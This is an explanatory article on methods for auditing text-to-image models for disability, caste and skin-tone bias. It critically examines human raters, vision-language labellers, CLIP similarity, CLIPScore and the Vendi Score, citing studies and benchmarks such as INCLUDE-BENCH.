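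| Question | SDXL: negative | SDXL: positive | DALL·E 3: negative | DALL·E 3: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere of the scene | 26.7% | 0% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Overall mood | 99.3% | 0.7% | 88.0% | 10.0% |
| Person's emotion | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

SDXL's images were more negative on all three questions, but the choice of question made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. Of the 300 SDXL images, 99.3% were negative in overall mood, while 2.7% were negative in the person's emotion. An auditor who asked only one of these questions could have reached a very different conclusion from one who asked the other.

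For the human evaluation, three people recruited online looked at pairs of images, one from each model, and chose the image that conveyed the more negative emotion or mood. Each rater judged 31 pairs, including one repeat. The raters chose the DALL·E 3 image in 66 of 93 judgements.

The raters often disagreed with each other. All three made the same choice for 17 pairs and split two to one on the other 14. Tian and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that works for more than two raters. When three raters split two to one, only one of the three possible pairings of raters agrees, so the observed agreement was

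(17 × 1 + 14 × 1/3) / 31 ≈ 0.70

Raters who picked DALL·E 3 at random 66 times out of 93 would agree with a probability of

(66/93)² + (27/93)² ≈ 0.59

Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieved:

(0.70 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.27

That is low, but the majority still chose the DALL·E 3 image in 24 of the 31 pairs, and coin tosses would produce a split that uneven only about three times in a thousand. Much of the strength of this result comes from one rater, who chose the DALL·E 3 image 27 times. The other two chose it 19 and 20 times, and either count on its own could be chance. The raters' stated confidence didn't help to identify the reliable judgements, since they were about as confident when they disagreed with the majority as when they agreed.

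Tian and colleagues think BLIP missed cues that people noticed. DALL·E 3 often showed its subjects alone in dark rooms with slumped or anxious postures, while BLIP tended to give neutral answers when a face showed no obvious emotion. This explanation is plausible, but two of BLIP's three questions were about the setting and the overall mood, so a gloomy room could have affected its answers even when the face looked neutral.

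The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The automatic method sorted single images into three bins, while the raters ranked two images against each other. For overall mood, 99.3% of SDXL's images and 88.0% of DALL·E 3's fell in the negative bin, so in a random pair with one image from each model, both would be negative about 87% of the time. The bins don't show which of two negative images is worse. Both results would be right if DALL·E 3 produced a few more cheerful images but its negative ones were much bleaker than SDXL's. Giving BLIP the same pairs as the raters would help test this.

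The two methods did agree on a larger contrast, between images of mental disorders and images of blindness, deafness and mobility impairment from the same model. The raters chose the mental disorder as more negative in 46 of 48 judgements for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3. BLIP's answers on overall mood were also more negative for mental disorders in both models.

Those measurements don't support Tian and colleagues' conclusion that DALL·E 3 widened the gap between mental and physical or sensory disabilities. For SDXL, the negative share was 99.3% for mental disorders and 34.3% for the others, a gap of 65 points. For DALL·E 3, the shares were 88.0% and 62.7%, a gap of 25 points. The gap in the human judgements was also smaller for DALL·E 3, although that difference could be due to chance.

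It is also hard to say how much sadness would be too much. An image of a person with depression may reasonably look sad, but if every image does, the set leaves out the ordinary days people with depression have. The three raters can't settle this on behalf of people with these conditions, because Tian and colleagues recruited them from the general public without asking about disability.

### When the labeller knows about the disability

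A labeller may also bring its own stereotypes to the image. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, tested this for vision-language models, which can describe pictures and which auditors use as machine labellers. They gave 15 models the same 200 synthetic images of people at work and in everyday life. Each model described every image once with no mention of disability, then nine more times with an instruction to consider that the person might have a particular type of disability, such as a hearing impairment. Because the image stayed the same, any systematic difference between the descriptions came from the wording of the prompt.

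Another language model compared each pair of descriptions and flagged claims about the person's abilities, feelings or limits that the neutral description did not support. The share of pairs with such claims ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 94.3% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with a median of about 41% across the 15 models. GPT-4o's rate was low partly because the model fully or partly declined to describe the person in about 42% of cases.

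Some of the additions were impossible to see in a photograph. One model, told that a man holding a cup of coffee might have a speech impairment, cited his "slurred speech" as evidence. Another suggested that a woman sweeping a floor might have obsessive-compulsive disorder. Open stereotyping, such as calling someone brave or inspiring because of a disability, was much rarer, at about 10% or less for every model.

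The prompt itself encouraged some of this, since asking for a description of a person "considering they may have" a disability could reasonably be read as inviting speculation. When Panda and colleagues added an instruction to be factual and avoid assumptions, the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 40.9% to 1.3%, while Gemma's fell only to 31.9%.

The exact rates also call for caution because the model that did the flagging never saw the images. It treated the neutral description as the truth, so if that description left something out, a correct observation in the second one could look like an invention. Two people checked 120 responses and agreed fairly well with the model, with a kappa of 0.72 for unsupported claims. But all 120 concerned vision impairment, so the check did not cover the category with the highest rate of unsupported claims (72.6%), sensory processing and cognitive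 disorders such as autism. In the abstract, Panda and colleagues describe their annotators as having lived experience of disability. In the appendix, they describe one as someone who has worked with accessibility technology and the other as a sighted language-technology practitioner.

Image audits should hide the prompt from the labeller. If a machine labeller knows that an image came from "photo of a deaf person", its answer about whether the person looks lonely may be based more on the word "deaf" than on the picture. This is an inference, because Panda and colleagues tested free descriptions rather than yes-or-no labels, but hiding the prompt is easy. Hiding it also makes sense for human annotators, though it works less well when nearly every image contains a wheelchair, because the labeller can then guess the prompt from the picture.

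Mentioning disability also affected descriptions of some people more than others. Descriptions of white men contained the most speculation, and those of Black women the least. If a labeller's errors differ between groups in this way, an audit could find a difference between the groups that isn't in the images.

### When machines label better than people

On some tasks, machine labellers are more accurate than people. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, tested three machine labellers on skin tone, using photographs already labelled on the ten-point Monk Skin Tone scale. Sixty people took the same kind of test after scanning a QR code in university buildings in Munich.

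| Labeller | Average error (scale points) | Correct on light, medium or dark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% |
| Best person | 1.20 | 72% |
| All 60 people | 1.46 | 59% |

GPT-5 mini did better at labeling skin tone than every human participant. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the people, who were untrained volunteers and probably took the test on phones with different screens in different light. It favored GPT-4o mini, because the researchers excluded missing and unusable answers instead of counting them as wrong, and about a quarter of that model's answers were missing. The photographs show only 19 individuals, though in varied poses and lighting. Still, an auditor who needs skin tone labels for thousands of images has good reason to prefer GPT-5 mini to untrained volunteers.

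Maurya and colleagues then used it to label 2,515 generated portraits of workers. The prompts described each worker as coming from a high-income or low-income family. GPT-5 mini placed 96.4% of the high-income portraits in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69.4% of the low-income portraits. The average gap between the two groups ranged from 0.79 to 1.61 points, depending on the image model.

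The smallest of those gaps is less than GPT-5 mini's average error on a single photograph, but that alone doesn't invalidate the gap. Each image model produced about 420 portraits per income level, and random errors mostly cancel out across that many. A constant error also cancels out, because if every tone label were one point too light, the gap between rich and poor would stay the same.

Errors don't cancel so neatly when an audit reports the share of images with some feature. The share that a labeller reports is

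reported share = (hit rate × true share) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true share))

Suppose a detector finds 95% of the wheelchairs that are there and wrongly reports one in 5% of the images without any. If wheelchairs really appear in 98% of images, the detector reports 93.2%, and nobody's conclusion changes. If a better model draws them in 5% of images, close to the Canadian figure for younger disabled men, the detector reports 9.5%. The auditor would conclude that the model draws almost twice as many wheelchairs as it does. The same detector can therefore be good enough to expose a stereotype and too crude to confirm that a developer has fixed it. By checking a sample by hand, an auditor can estimate both error rates and correct the result:

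true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (9.5 − 5) / (95 − 5), which is 5%.

This correction fails if the error rates depend on who is in the picture or what surrounds them. In the skin tone audit, the high-income and low-income portraits may have differed in clothing and lighting as well as skin. If GPT-5 mini tends to read a person in worn clothes or a dim room as darker, some of the measured gap comes from the labeller. Half of the prompts asked for a plain background and a neutral expression, and the gap was somewhat smaller for these but persisted. The background therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but clothing could still contribute to it. Maurya and colleagues tested their labellers only on real photographs and suggest testing them on generated ones next.

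## Measuring sets of images by similarity and skin tone

An auditor can find a model's default depiction without labelling images, deciding in advance which objects to count, or having to spot details such as hearing aids. The auditor generates one set of images from a generic prompt, such as "photo of a person with a disability", and several more from specific prompts, then uses CLIP or a similar model to compute the cosine similarity between each generic image and each specific one. The generic images most resemble the specific set with the highest average similarity.

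### Which disability is the default

Tian and colleagues ran this test in July 2025, separately from their work on mood. They generated 100 images from the generic prompt and 100 each for mobility impairment, blindness and deafness, using both SDXL and DALL·E 3. Each figure below averages 100 × 100 = 10,000 similarities.

| Generic images compared with | SDXL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 0.9013 | 0.8435 |
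| Blindness | 0.8081 | 0.8003 |
| Deafness | 0.8229 | 0.7935 |

All of these averages are high, partly because all the images are photo-like pictures of people from the same model. To bring out the differences, the researchers computed a relative similarity for each generic image i and each category c:

Δᵢ(c) = simᵢ(c) − [1/(K − 1)] × Σ simᵢ(c′)

Here simᵢ(c) is the image's similarity to category c, K is the number of categories, and the sum runs over every category c′ other than c. In words, it is the similarity to one disability minus the average similarity to the others. Averaging over all the generic images gives the same result as putting the means from the table into the formula. For mobility impairment in SDXL, that is

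0.9013 − (0.8081 + 0.8229)/2 = 0.9013 − 0.8155 ≈ 0.086

and in DALL·E 3 it is

0.8435 − (0.8003 + 0.7935)/2 = 0.8435 − 0.7969 ≈ 0.047

Blindness scores −0.054 in SDXL and −0.018 in DALL·E 3, and deafness scores −0.032 and −0.028. The three relative scores always sum to zero, so these negative scores reflect mobility impairment's positive score and aren't separate evidence that the models neglect blind and deaf people.

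Mobility's lead over blindness is much too consistent to be chance. Tian and colleagues report an effect size called delta, which usually means Cliff's delta with their kind of test. If so, a random mobility score from SDXL's generic images would be higher than a random blindness score about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 91.5% for DALL·E 3.

They conclude that both models default to mobility impairment and that DALL·E 3 is somewhat more balanced. The first conclusion is convincing for SDXL, because audits of other Stable Diffusion models found wheelchairs in almost every image. The second is less convincing, because the size of the lead also depends on how different the specific sets look from one another.

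To see why, suppose every generic image looks like a typical member of one of the specific sets. Suppose also that two images from the same set have an average similarity of 0.92, and two from different sets 0.80. If a share w of the generic images show mobility impairment and the rest split evenly between blindness and deafness, the lead is

(0.92 − 0.80) × (1.5w − 0.5)

SDXL's lead of 0.086 would then mean that about 81% of its generic images show mobility impairment. If DALL·E 3's sets were harder to tell apart, with a difference of 0.05 instead of 0.12, its smaller lead would mean about 96%, making it the less balanced model. An auditor can convert a lead into a share only by knowing the similarities within and between the specific sets, which Tian and colleagues' tables do not include. An auditor could more simply count wheelchairs in the same 200 generic images.

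### Caste in Stable Diffusion

An earlier audit, *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, 2024), applied the same method to caste, a hereditary hierarchy that historically tied families in South Asia to particular occupations. It classes Brahmins, Kshatriyas and Vaishyas as high-caste, and Shudras, Dalits (formerly called "untouchables") and Adivasis (India's Indigenous peoples) as caste-oppressed.

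In January 2024, Ghosh used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 images from the prompt "a front-facing image of a person from India" and 100 from each of eight versions with a caste label. He then repeated all nine prompts with "at work" added. The scores measure how closely each labelled set resembled the matching set without a caste label.

| Label added to the prompt | Person | Person at work |
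|---|---|---|
| High-caste | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Brahmin | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Kshatriya | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vaishya | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Low-caste | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Shudra | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Adivasi | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Dalit | 0.37 | 0.44 |

A score of 0.77 is about as high as these scores get. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) compared 50 images that the same model had generated from a single prompt for "a person". Each image's average similarity to the other 49 fell between 0.67 and 0.83. Adding "high-caste" to the prompt therefore changed the images little more than regenerating them would have, but adding "low-caste" changed them noticeably.

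Ghosh also examined the images by hand. Low-caste and Shudra people often appeared shirtless, with farmland or mud houses behind them, and 19% of the Shudra images were in greyscale. Of the Dalit images, 81% showed large groups, apparently at protests, although the prompt asked for one person. The same percentage contained blue, which has long been associated with Dalit political movements.

The work prompts produced an even sharper division. Between 77% and 81% of the images for the unlabelled and high-caste prompts showed people at a desk or on a chair, typing or writing. In the 400 images for the four caste-oppressed labels, nobody typed or wrote. People laid bricks, carried loads, worked in fields or swept streets. Finding no such images in 400 means their true rate is probably below 1%, which is lower than any plausible rate of office work among these groups, so the images do not depict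 them accurately.

Ghosh concludes that Stable Diffusion equates being Indian with being high-caste. He connects this to "castelessness", the idea that high-caste people can present themselves as having no caste while others remain marked by theirs. The similarity scores support part of this, since they show that high-caste labels barely change the images. But cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish between the default Indian looking Brahmin and the word "Brahmin" having little effect on the model's output. The specific high-caste labels did have some effect, because they gave the work images more rural backgrounds. Under either explanation, the prompt "Indian person" usually produces a single face against a plain or blurred background, while "Dalit person" usually produces a crowd.

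The Dalit score of 0.37 needs particular care because it compares crowds with single faces. Without "at work" in the prompt, the Dalit score was 0.21 below the Adivasi score. With "at work", the Dalit images showed one person each, and the gap shrank to 0.02. The longer prompt changed other things too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of framing, but it suggests that framing caused much of the unusually low score. The manual check is better evidence of the stereotype than the score is.

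Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) later questioned whether to use caste labels at all. In *Beyond Categories of Caste*, they argue that caste is a relation between people, which portraits of individuals can't capture. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash image model to generate 1,536 images from prompts that put one or two named people in everyday situations such as eating, praying and studying. The 16 names they used had upper-caste, lower-caste or ambiguous surnames, or no surname.

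In one image of two people eating, a woman with an upper-caste name sits in a clean home, while the person with a lower-caste name eats in a village shack. In another, a person with a lower-caste name does cleaning work near a banner reading "Bhangi Colony", which labels the area as belonging to a lower-caste community. Some people without surnames also appear doing caste-coded work, such as pottery. Singh and colleagues generated only one image for each combination and interpreted selected examples closely, so their study can't establish how often such images occur. But the examples show that a newer commercial model can produce the kind of pictures Ghosh found, without a caste label in the prompt.

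### What raises a similarity score

A high similarity score doesn't show which feature caused it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that the surroundings often influence CLIP's predictions more than the object does. Railway tracks, for example, make it favour trains. Camera distance could have a similar effect in images of disability. A picture of a wheelchair user usually has to show most of the body, while a picture of a deaf person may show only the head and shoulders. A generic image of someone standing on a garden path could therefore score closer to the mobility set than to the deafness set, even with no wheelchair in it.

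Tian and colleagues recognise the problem, but answer that their three disabilities have visible markers and that they use the scores only to compare categories. The comparison helps because subtracting one similarity from another removes the effect of whatever all of a model's images have in common, such as its usual style, but not the effect of a background or camera distance associated with one disability in particular.

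Variety within a set also affects the score. If every embedding has length 1, the average of all 10,000 similarities equals the dot product of the two sets' average embeddings. Suppose every default image has the embedding (1, 0). A second set whose embeddings are also all (1, 0) scores 1. A third set, half at (0.6, 0.8) and half at (0.6, −0.8), averages (0.6, 0) and scores only 0.6, although its average points in the same direction. A low score can therefore mean that a set looks different from the default, or that its images differ more from each other.

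The same arithmetic weakens the argument Ghosh bases on averaging 10,000 comparisons for each score. Those comparisons all come from 200 images, so the score is only as precise as 200 images allow.

Ghosh gives three reasons for using CLIP. An earlier study using the same method attributed its patterns to Stable Diffusion rather than CLIP. Stable Diffusion is built on CLIP, so a different measuring model would bring in outside biases. CLIP also captures more than a comparison of raw pixel colours would.

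The last point is fair, but the argument from shared architecture is weak. Stable Diffusion 2.1 replaced CLIP with OpenCLIP as its text encoder, as *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) notes. Even if the generator and the measuring model were the same, a bias they shared could go unnoticed. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) found that CLIP matched pictures of male medical professionals to "doctor" 0.02 more strongly than pictures of female ones, and to "nurse" 0.061 less strongly. Those scores compare images with words, so the bias may differ in size in comparisons between images.

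Direct tests of CLIP as an auditing tool have given mixed results. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tested it on photographs of real people, with 50 per group. CLIP correctly linked beards with men and showed no significant difference between Latino and white people for the word "person". These are easy cases, and a sample this small could miss a modest bias.

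*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) puts CLIP similarity to a harder test by comparing it with human ratings of bias. Its tool generates images for a prompt and for variants that change one attribute, such as gender or age, then measures bias by how unevenly the original images resemble the variants. One version of the tool used average CLIP similarity, as Tian and Ghosh did. The other asked a machine labeller questions about each image and compared how often each word appeared in the answers. People rated how biased the images looked on each attribute, and the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.51 for the word-based version and 0.07 for the CLIP-based version.

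A correlation of 0.07 is close to zero. The test measured whether CLIP could rank different kinds of bias, such as gender against age, which is harder than detecting that two sets of images both contain wheelchairs. Still, the low correlation is a good reason not to rely on small differences in similarity. Another advantage of the words is that an auditor can read them and see what changed.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarities can be arbitrary for some simple linear models, because they depend on technical training choices unrelated to how alike the items are. CLIP should be safer than those models because its training uses cosine similarity, but that training compares images with captions and never directly compares one image with another.

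For these reasons, scores from different audits aren't comparable. The lowest average in Tian and colleagues' table, 0.79, is higher than the highest in Ghosh's, 0.77, but this doesn't show that DALL·E 3's images of deaf people resemble its images of disabled people more than Stable Diffusion's images of Brahmins resemble its images of Indians. The audits used different image models and prompts, and may have used different versions of CLIP.

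Auditors could easily rule out some of these explanations by blanking out the backgrounds, cropping every person to the same size and computing the scores again. If mobility impairment lost its lead when they also covered the wheelchairs, they would know the wheelchairs had caused it.

### Skin tone as a named feature

Researchers can also measure one visible property directly. Wilson and colleagues measured skin tone for 93 stigmatised identities, meaning traits that a society devalues. Their list comes from psychology and includes psoriasis, deafness, bipolar disorder, a criminal record and being South Asian. They generated 50 images per identity from each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, plus 50 of "a person" with no stated stigma.

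The researchers used a neural network to find the skin in each image and excluded images in which skin covered less than 10% of the picture. They then converted the skin's colours to CIELAB, a colour system designed so that equal distances between colours look like roughly equal differences to people. From the converted colours they took a lightness value, L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and a hue angle, which is lower for redder skin and higher for yellower skin.

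They measured how uniform the skin tones were using ΔE, a standard formula for how different two colours look. A ΔE of zero means the colours are identical, and people see skin tones within about 5 of each other as very similar or indistinguishable. For each prompt, they calculated the average ΔE between each image's skin tone and the average tone for that prompt. A low average means everyone in the set has nearly the same skin tone.

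| Prompts | L* in 1.5 | L* in 2.1 | L* in XL | ΔE in 1.5 | ΔE in 2.1 | ΔE in XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated stigma | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| All 93 identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Disability (11 prompts) | 69.7 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| Race and ethnicity (7 prompts) | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| "Working class or poor" (1 prompt) | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

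Wilson and colleagues report that skin tones for stigmatised identities became 13.5% darker from version 1.5 to XL, and conclude that newer models increasingly associate stigma with dark skin. But the comparison images also darkened, by 8.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the stigmatised identities, and the researchers say the darkening doesn't seem unique to stigma. Most of it was a general change in how the model draws people, away from the very light default skin tones of version 1.5.

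The exceptions were race and poverty. Without the seven racial and ethnic prompts and the one for "working class or poor", the average skin lightness in XL was 58.3, the same as for people with no stated stigma. For Black or African American people, it fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in XL. It fell even further for "working class or poor", although this was measured from only 50 images per version. Disabled people had slightly lighter skin than the comparison group in all three versions.

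The researchers also found that multiracial people had an average lightness below 60 in the two later versions. They interpret this as hypodescent, the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. But people with no stated stigma averaged about 58 in the same versions, so an average below 60 is weak evidence of hypodescent.

The loss of variety in XL is clearer. About two thirds of the images of stigmatised identities had a ΔE below 5, up from about 30% in the earlier versions. The spread of lightness was also 19–32% smaller than in three collections of photographs of real faces, which already under-represent darker and yellower skin. Here too, the change affected everyone, with the average ΔE falling by about 40% for people with no stated stigma and about 44% for the 93 identities. In XL, the two averages differ by 0.2, which is too little for anyone to see.

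The study's abstract goes further, describing racial and ethnic identities as more uniform in skin tone than other identities, stigmatised or not. They were more uniform than most in version 1.5, but in XL they were slightly more varied than the comparison group and than seven of the eleven other categories of stigma.

Measuring skin tone avoids the main weakness of similarity scores because the auditor knows which feature the number describes, but lighting can still distort the result. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023), which developed the colour measurements, warns that a dim room, a colour cast or make-up can make skin appear much darker or redder than it is. Wilson and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding "neutral background, daylight" to every prompt, but they accept that the models may still have lit some identities differently.

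Other details can also shift skin tone in generated images. *TrueSkin* (2025) found that the image model FLUX.1-dev tended to draw darker skin when a prompt mentioned braided hair, even if the prompt also asked for pale skin. An identity might therefore change skin tone indirectly, through the hair or clothes that the model associates with it.

The very dark images for "working class or poor" could result from darker skin, dirt on the face or dimmer lighting. Every prompt asked for a neutral background, so an auditor could check for dimmer lighting by measuring the brightness of the background behind each person. If the backgrounds in those images were also much darker than in the others, lighting would explain at least part of the difference.

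## INCLUDE-BENCH: scoring disability images at scale

Tevissen's audit of disability used two prompts, and Tian and colleagues tested two models. In July 2026, Lichtenberg and colleagues published a much larger benchmark, INCLUDE-BENCH, which has 352 prompts. They generated 20 images per prompt with each of 17 models:

352 × 20 × 17 = 119,680 images

Fifteen of the models are open, including FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The other two are Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini. At 30 seconds per image, a person would need about 1,000 hours to get through them all, so Lichtenberg and colleagues used other AI models to label and score them. Their results depend on how well those models handle pictures of disabled people.

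### Prompts, crops and clusters

The prompts describe a person as disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, mute or deafblind, or mention no impairment. Each of these eight versions accounts for about 15,000 images, and the version without an impairment is the baseline. The prompts also fall into four subsets:

| Subset | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| No-Context | Nothing |
| Only-Context | A setting |
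| Actions | An activity, such as cooking, reading a book or sending messages |
| Bias | No setting, but an attempt to reduce bias |

Lichtenberg and colleagues cropped the images to the person using SAM 3, a model that finds whatever object a user names. The background can distort similarity scores, and cropping removes much of it. They then sorted the images by appearance into ten clusters, used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to caption images and answer questions about them, and calculated scores with CLIP.

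Clustering groups images that look alike, so an auditor can look for what each group has in common without starting from a checklist. In INCLUDE-BENCH, wheelchairs dominated two clusters, blindfolds were prominent in another, and hand gestures were the third recurring sign of disability. Prompts for "disabled" and "mobility impaired" people produced mostly images with wheelchairs in all 17 models, so the pattern that Tevissen found in four models in 2024 persists in much newer ones.

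The blindfolds are a different kind of error from the wheelchairs. Some disabled people use wheelchairs, so an auditor has to decide how many are too many. But a blindfold is something sighted people wear to block their vision, not an aid for blind people, so almost any blindfold in an image of a blind person is an error.

Ten clusters are enough to show what a model usually draws, but too few to show all the less common images. If 200 of the 119,680 images showed someone with a prosthetic arm, the algorithm would probably put them in a larger cluster with images of other people in similar poses.

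### How well an image matches its prompt

To measure how closely the images fit their prompts, Lichtenberg and colleagues used CLIPScore. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it for grading captions of photographs. The formula is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the CLIP embedding of the caption and v is the CLIP embedding of the image. The cosine similarity between a text and an image usually falls between 0 and about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores to a range of roughly 0 to 1. INCLUDE-BENCH leaves out the multiplication. This doesn't change the rankings, but a score of 0.30 in INCLUDE-BENCH corresponds to 0.75 on the original scale.

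CLIPScore works well for literal descriptions. Hessel and colleagues collected 250 personal photographs that had never appeared online and got two machine-written captions for each. In 86% of cases, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that most of the three human judges preferred. For captions of news photographs, the figure was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The better news captions often contained facts that nobody could verify from the picture, such as which organisation had arranged a house tour.

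Images of disability can have the same problem. A picture of a deaf woman reading a newspaper may be accurate and still contain nothing that CLIP can match to the word "deaf".

### How varied a set of images is

Lichtenberg and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng adapted from ecology in *The Vendi Score* (2022). Ecologists describe a population by its effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, but if one species dominates and the other nine are very rare, the number is only slightly above one.

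The Vendi Score replaces species with similarities. For a set of n images, the auditor makes an n × n table of the similarity between every pair, with 1 wherever an image meets itself. The auditor divides every entry by n and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how the set's content is spread over n independent directions. The score is then

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

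If all the images are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no image resembles any other, every eigenvalue is 1/n, and the score is n.

Suppose a model produces 20 images for a prompt, and every pair has a similarity of 0.8. One eigenvalue is (1 + 19 × 0.8)/20 = 0.81, and the other 19 are each (1 − 0.8)/20 = 0.01. The Vendi Score is

exp(−0.81 ln 0.81 − 19 × 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ exp(0.171 + 0.875) ≈ 2.85

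The 20 images contain about as much variety as three completely different ones. A small rise in similarity, to 0.9, changes the eigenvalues to 0.905 and 0.005 and lowers the score by more than a third, to about 1.81.

The score also depends on the number of images. At the same similarity of 0.8, 100 images would score about 4.09, compared with 2.85 for 20 images. Comparing two prompts with 20 images each is fair, but clusters usually differ in size, so an auditor should compare samples of equal size from each cluster.

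The standard formula also gives little weight to a rare exception. If 19 of 20 images show the same wheelchair user and the last is completely different, the score is only 1.22. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces variants of different orders, with lower orders more sensitive to rare items. For the same 20 images, order 0.1 gives 1.85 and infinite order gives 1.05. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. An auditor who wants to know whether a model ever shows anything other than the wheelchair user should use a low order.

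A harder problem is that the term "diversity" leaves open what should vary. A set of wheelchair users with different hair and clothes could score higher than a set of similar-looking people with different disabilities, depending on which differences the embeddings capture. Friedman and Dieng present the choice of similarity function as a strength, because users can define the kind of diversity they want. They also designed the score to work without a reference distribution, so an auditor can't use it to determine how much diversity a set should have.

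People also struggle to judge diversity when no attribute is specified. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, asked people which of two sets of images was more diverse. Without being told which attribute to compare, people chose the intended answer 30% of the time with four images per set, about what guessing would achieve. Naming the attribute, such as the material of a chair, raised this to 82.5%. With eight images per set, people reached 77.9% when they were told the attribute and had to count its variations before answering.

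The researchers then compared the Vendi Score with thousands of such judgements. With the best embeddings they tried, the score matched people's judgements about 65% of the time, rising to 80% for pairs of image models that differed more. Their test covered food, nature and everyday objects, so the match could be better or worse for pictures of people. Still, 65% is too low to put much weight on small differences in Vendi Score between groups or models.

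### The trade-off between matching and variety

Across INCLUDE-BENCH, images for "mobility impaired" and "disabled" had the highest CLIPScores and the lowest diversity. Images for "blind", "deaf", "mute" and "deafblind" had moderate CLIPScores and more diversity. Among the clusters, the two wheelchair clusters and the blindfold cluster matched their prompts best, and the wheelchair clusters were also the least varied. Clusters showing people with sensory impairments in active or intellectual roles matched their prompts less well.

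CLIPScores were lowest in the Actions subset and highest when the prompt gave no context. Within the Actions subset, images of thinking and communicating matched their prompts better than images of housework or getting around. They were also more varied than images of physical tasks.

Lichtenberg and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity, which they attribute to over-weighting diagnostic features. A wheelchair, for example, makes a disability easy to recognise but makes the people in the images look alike.

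The trade-off isn't an artefact of the arithmetic. If every image in a set has a cosine similarity of c with the prompt, the average similarity between images must be at least c². With c = 0.3, a typical CLIPScore before multiplication, the minimum is only 0.09. Images can therefore have a typical CLIP match with the prompt and still look very different from each other.

A more serious possibility is that CLIP scores stereotyped images higher than equally accurate images without the stereotype. If it does, stereotyped images seem to match the prompt better partly because of CLIP's bias.

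Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested this kind of bias directly. For each prompt, they paired images of an unusual example of the category with every detail right and a typical example with one detail wrong. One prompt asked for an animal by a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach, and the other showed a cat but got the branch wrong. A good measure should give the cockroach image a higher score.

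| Judge | Correct for animals | Correct for people | Correct for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% | 38% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |

If CLIP had simply failed to detect the wrong details, it would have been right about half the time. It was right much less often, which suggests that it gave typical images higher scores. The two kinds of image had nearly identical visual quality scores, so quality probably doesn't explain the result.

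The pairs involving people covered religion, nationality and sexual orientation, but not disability. The errors were also small, such as the wrong number of books on a desk. Roy and colleagues therefore show that typicality can outweigh a minor detail, but it might not outweigh something as central to the prompt as blindness. Still, INCLUDE-BENCH compares images of wheelchair users with images of less typical disabled people, so the bias could account for some of the trade-off.

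CLIP is also worse at recognising some of the objects that would appear in less stereotyped images. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP on frames from videos that blind and low-vision people took of their belongings. In cluttered scenes, CLIP identified everyday objects 50.9% of the time, but objects that assist blind people only 25.8% of the time. Braille note-takers and talking-book devices were among the worst recognised.

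The training data is a likely cause. After allowing for the number of search terms, Massiceti and colleagues found that captions in three large training sets mentioned these assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than ordinary ones. Larger training sets improved accuracy overall, but the gap stayed about the same.

An image of a blind woman typing on a braille note-taker could get a low CLIPScore because CLIP doesn't recognise the device. An image of a man in a blindfold might score higher, since CLIP only needs to connect covered eyes with blindness. This would produce the pattern in INCLUDE-BENCH even if both images matched the prompt equally well.

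Some image models also use CLIP, and *Fair Diffusion* (2023) identifies it as one reason the bias in Stable Diffusion's output differs from the bias in its training data. For those models, a high score may partly reflect the use of CLIP in both generating and scoring the images.

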